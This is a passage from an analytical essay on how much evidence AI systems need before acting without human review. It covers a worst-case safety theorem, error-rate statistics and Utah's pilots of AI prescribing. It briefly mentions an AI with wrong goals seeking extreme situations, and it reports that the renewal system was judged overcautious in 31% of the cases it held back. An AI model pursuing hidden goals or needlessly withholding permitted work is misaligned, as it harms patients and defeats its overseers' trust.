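More importantly, the proof requires perfection. Yao says the result still holds when some error is acceptable, but only if the tolerance is below the system's smallest possible nonzero error rate, so even one bad input is too many. If a system receives 100 yes-or-no facts about each case, and all combinations are equally likely, one bad combination gives an error rate of about one in 10³⁰. The theorem doesn't cover a tolerance as large as one in a billion for that system, and three billion random trials without an error would be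 enough evidence that the system meets it, whatever its complexity. With only 20 facts the theorem does apply, but a computer could try all of the roughly one million combinations. Yao claims that a tolerance of one in a billion falls within the theorem's range for any sufficiently complex system, but complex systems fall outside that range.

Yao also reports that only 0.372% of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies met a 1% safety limit. Developers, however, train and select their models rather than choosing them at random.

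Yao's best defence of the worst-case standard is that a capable system with the wrong goal seeks out extreme situations instead of meeting them at random. An attacker does the same, so random trials are weak evidence of safety against either, as Jones and colleagues also recognise. This is a good reason to demand more than a low average error rate from a powerful agent that could cause a disaster, but it gives little reason to hold a program that reads X-rays to a standard that no aircraft meets.

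### Where AI may already decide alone

Regulators have allowed some medical AI to act alone on far weaker evidence than aviation would require. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, which can cause blindness, and gives a result without a specialist interpreting the images. In its main trial of 900 patients, it caught about 87% of those with more than mild disease. Missing about one case in eight is easier to accept because many people with diabetes skip the specialist's examination, and they can repeat the test.

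Utah has gone further by letting AI take part in prescribing. In January 2026 the state suspended some of its rules for Doctronic, a company whose system renews existing prescriptions. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the system covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs.

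Doctors were to review the Utah prescription-renewal AI's output for the first 250 patients. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) gives the figure as 250 renewals in each class of drug. Even if all 250 cases were free of errors, by the rule of three we could rule out only error rates above 1.2%, with 95% confidence. The hypothetical service with 10 million renewals a year needed an error rate of one in 100,000, and demonstrating that would require 300,000 cases without an error.

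When the pilot launched, Doctronic claimed that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The results of the first five months were mixed. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It flagged the remaining cases for more information or a closer check, and Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that the doctors found this too cautious in 31% of them.

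| Out of 1,000 requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| System held back (280) | 193 | 87 |

The 65 are the disagreements that could hurt someone, although the system isn't always the one that's wrong. Doctronic rated the risk from the disagreements it analysed as minor to moderate at most. But its own doctors reviewed the cases, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

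The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, mentions no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately. In April the state's medical licensing board asked for an immediate suspension, but the state refused, pointing out that a doctor still reviewed every renewal. Doctronic told ABC News that it expected to move to full automation soon (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). In October, Origo reported that every renewal still needed a doctor's approval.

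That month Utah also began letting an app from Nolla Health write first-time prescriptions for acne. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), doctors approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 400 after the app has sent them, and then check a sample of at least 10% each month.

According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app can move to the next phase only if it agrees with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never misses a "hard stop", a reason why a patient must not have the drug. Zero misses is weak evidence of a low miss rate when hard stops are rare. If five of the first 100 patients have one, catching all five wouldn't rule out a 45% miss rate.

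The low stakes make this evidence easier to accept. The app can choose from only eight creams and gels, and the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. When L is that small, the tolerable p is large. For a drug that can kill, 100 patients would be far too few.

### Is autonomous use contracting?

Naito predicts that autonomous use of AI in high-stakes settings will shrink, and cites as evidence the EU's restrictions on high-risk AI and the checks that medical AI must pass. But these rules set conditions on use, so use can still grow if companies meet them.

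Most recent decisions have instead allowed AI to do more. Besides Nolla's permission, Utah approved a second prescription-renewal service and one that plans physical therapy. Both will be supervised less if they perform well. ABC News reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. The US government has proposed a new way for Medicare, its health insurance programme for older people, to pay for medical software, including AI that examines retinas. Waymo's driverless mileage more than doubled in the nine months to June 2026.

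The use of AI in health care has also met resistance. About 40 states have passed laws on how health providers may use AI in care, according to Holland & Knight, and Utah removed two drugs from Doctronic's list after the licensing board objected. But a contraction would require AI to lose authority it already had, and Doctronic has so far been slow to gain any.

These cases only partly test the prediction. Renewing a blood-pressure drug is very different from designing a nuclear reactor or setting national-security strategy, where Naito expects AI to be excluded, and regulators might still withdraw permission after a serious accident. The latest version of Naito's paper keeps the prediction and adds data from about 25,000 preprints, which show output accelerating in fields that work mainly with information. The data support his premise about volume, but they don't measure how much authority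 people have given AI or taken away from it.
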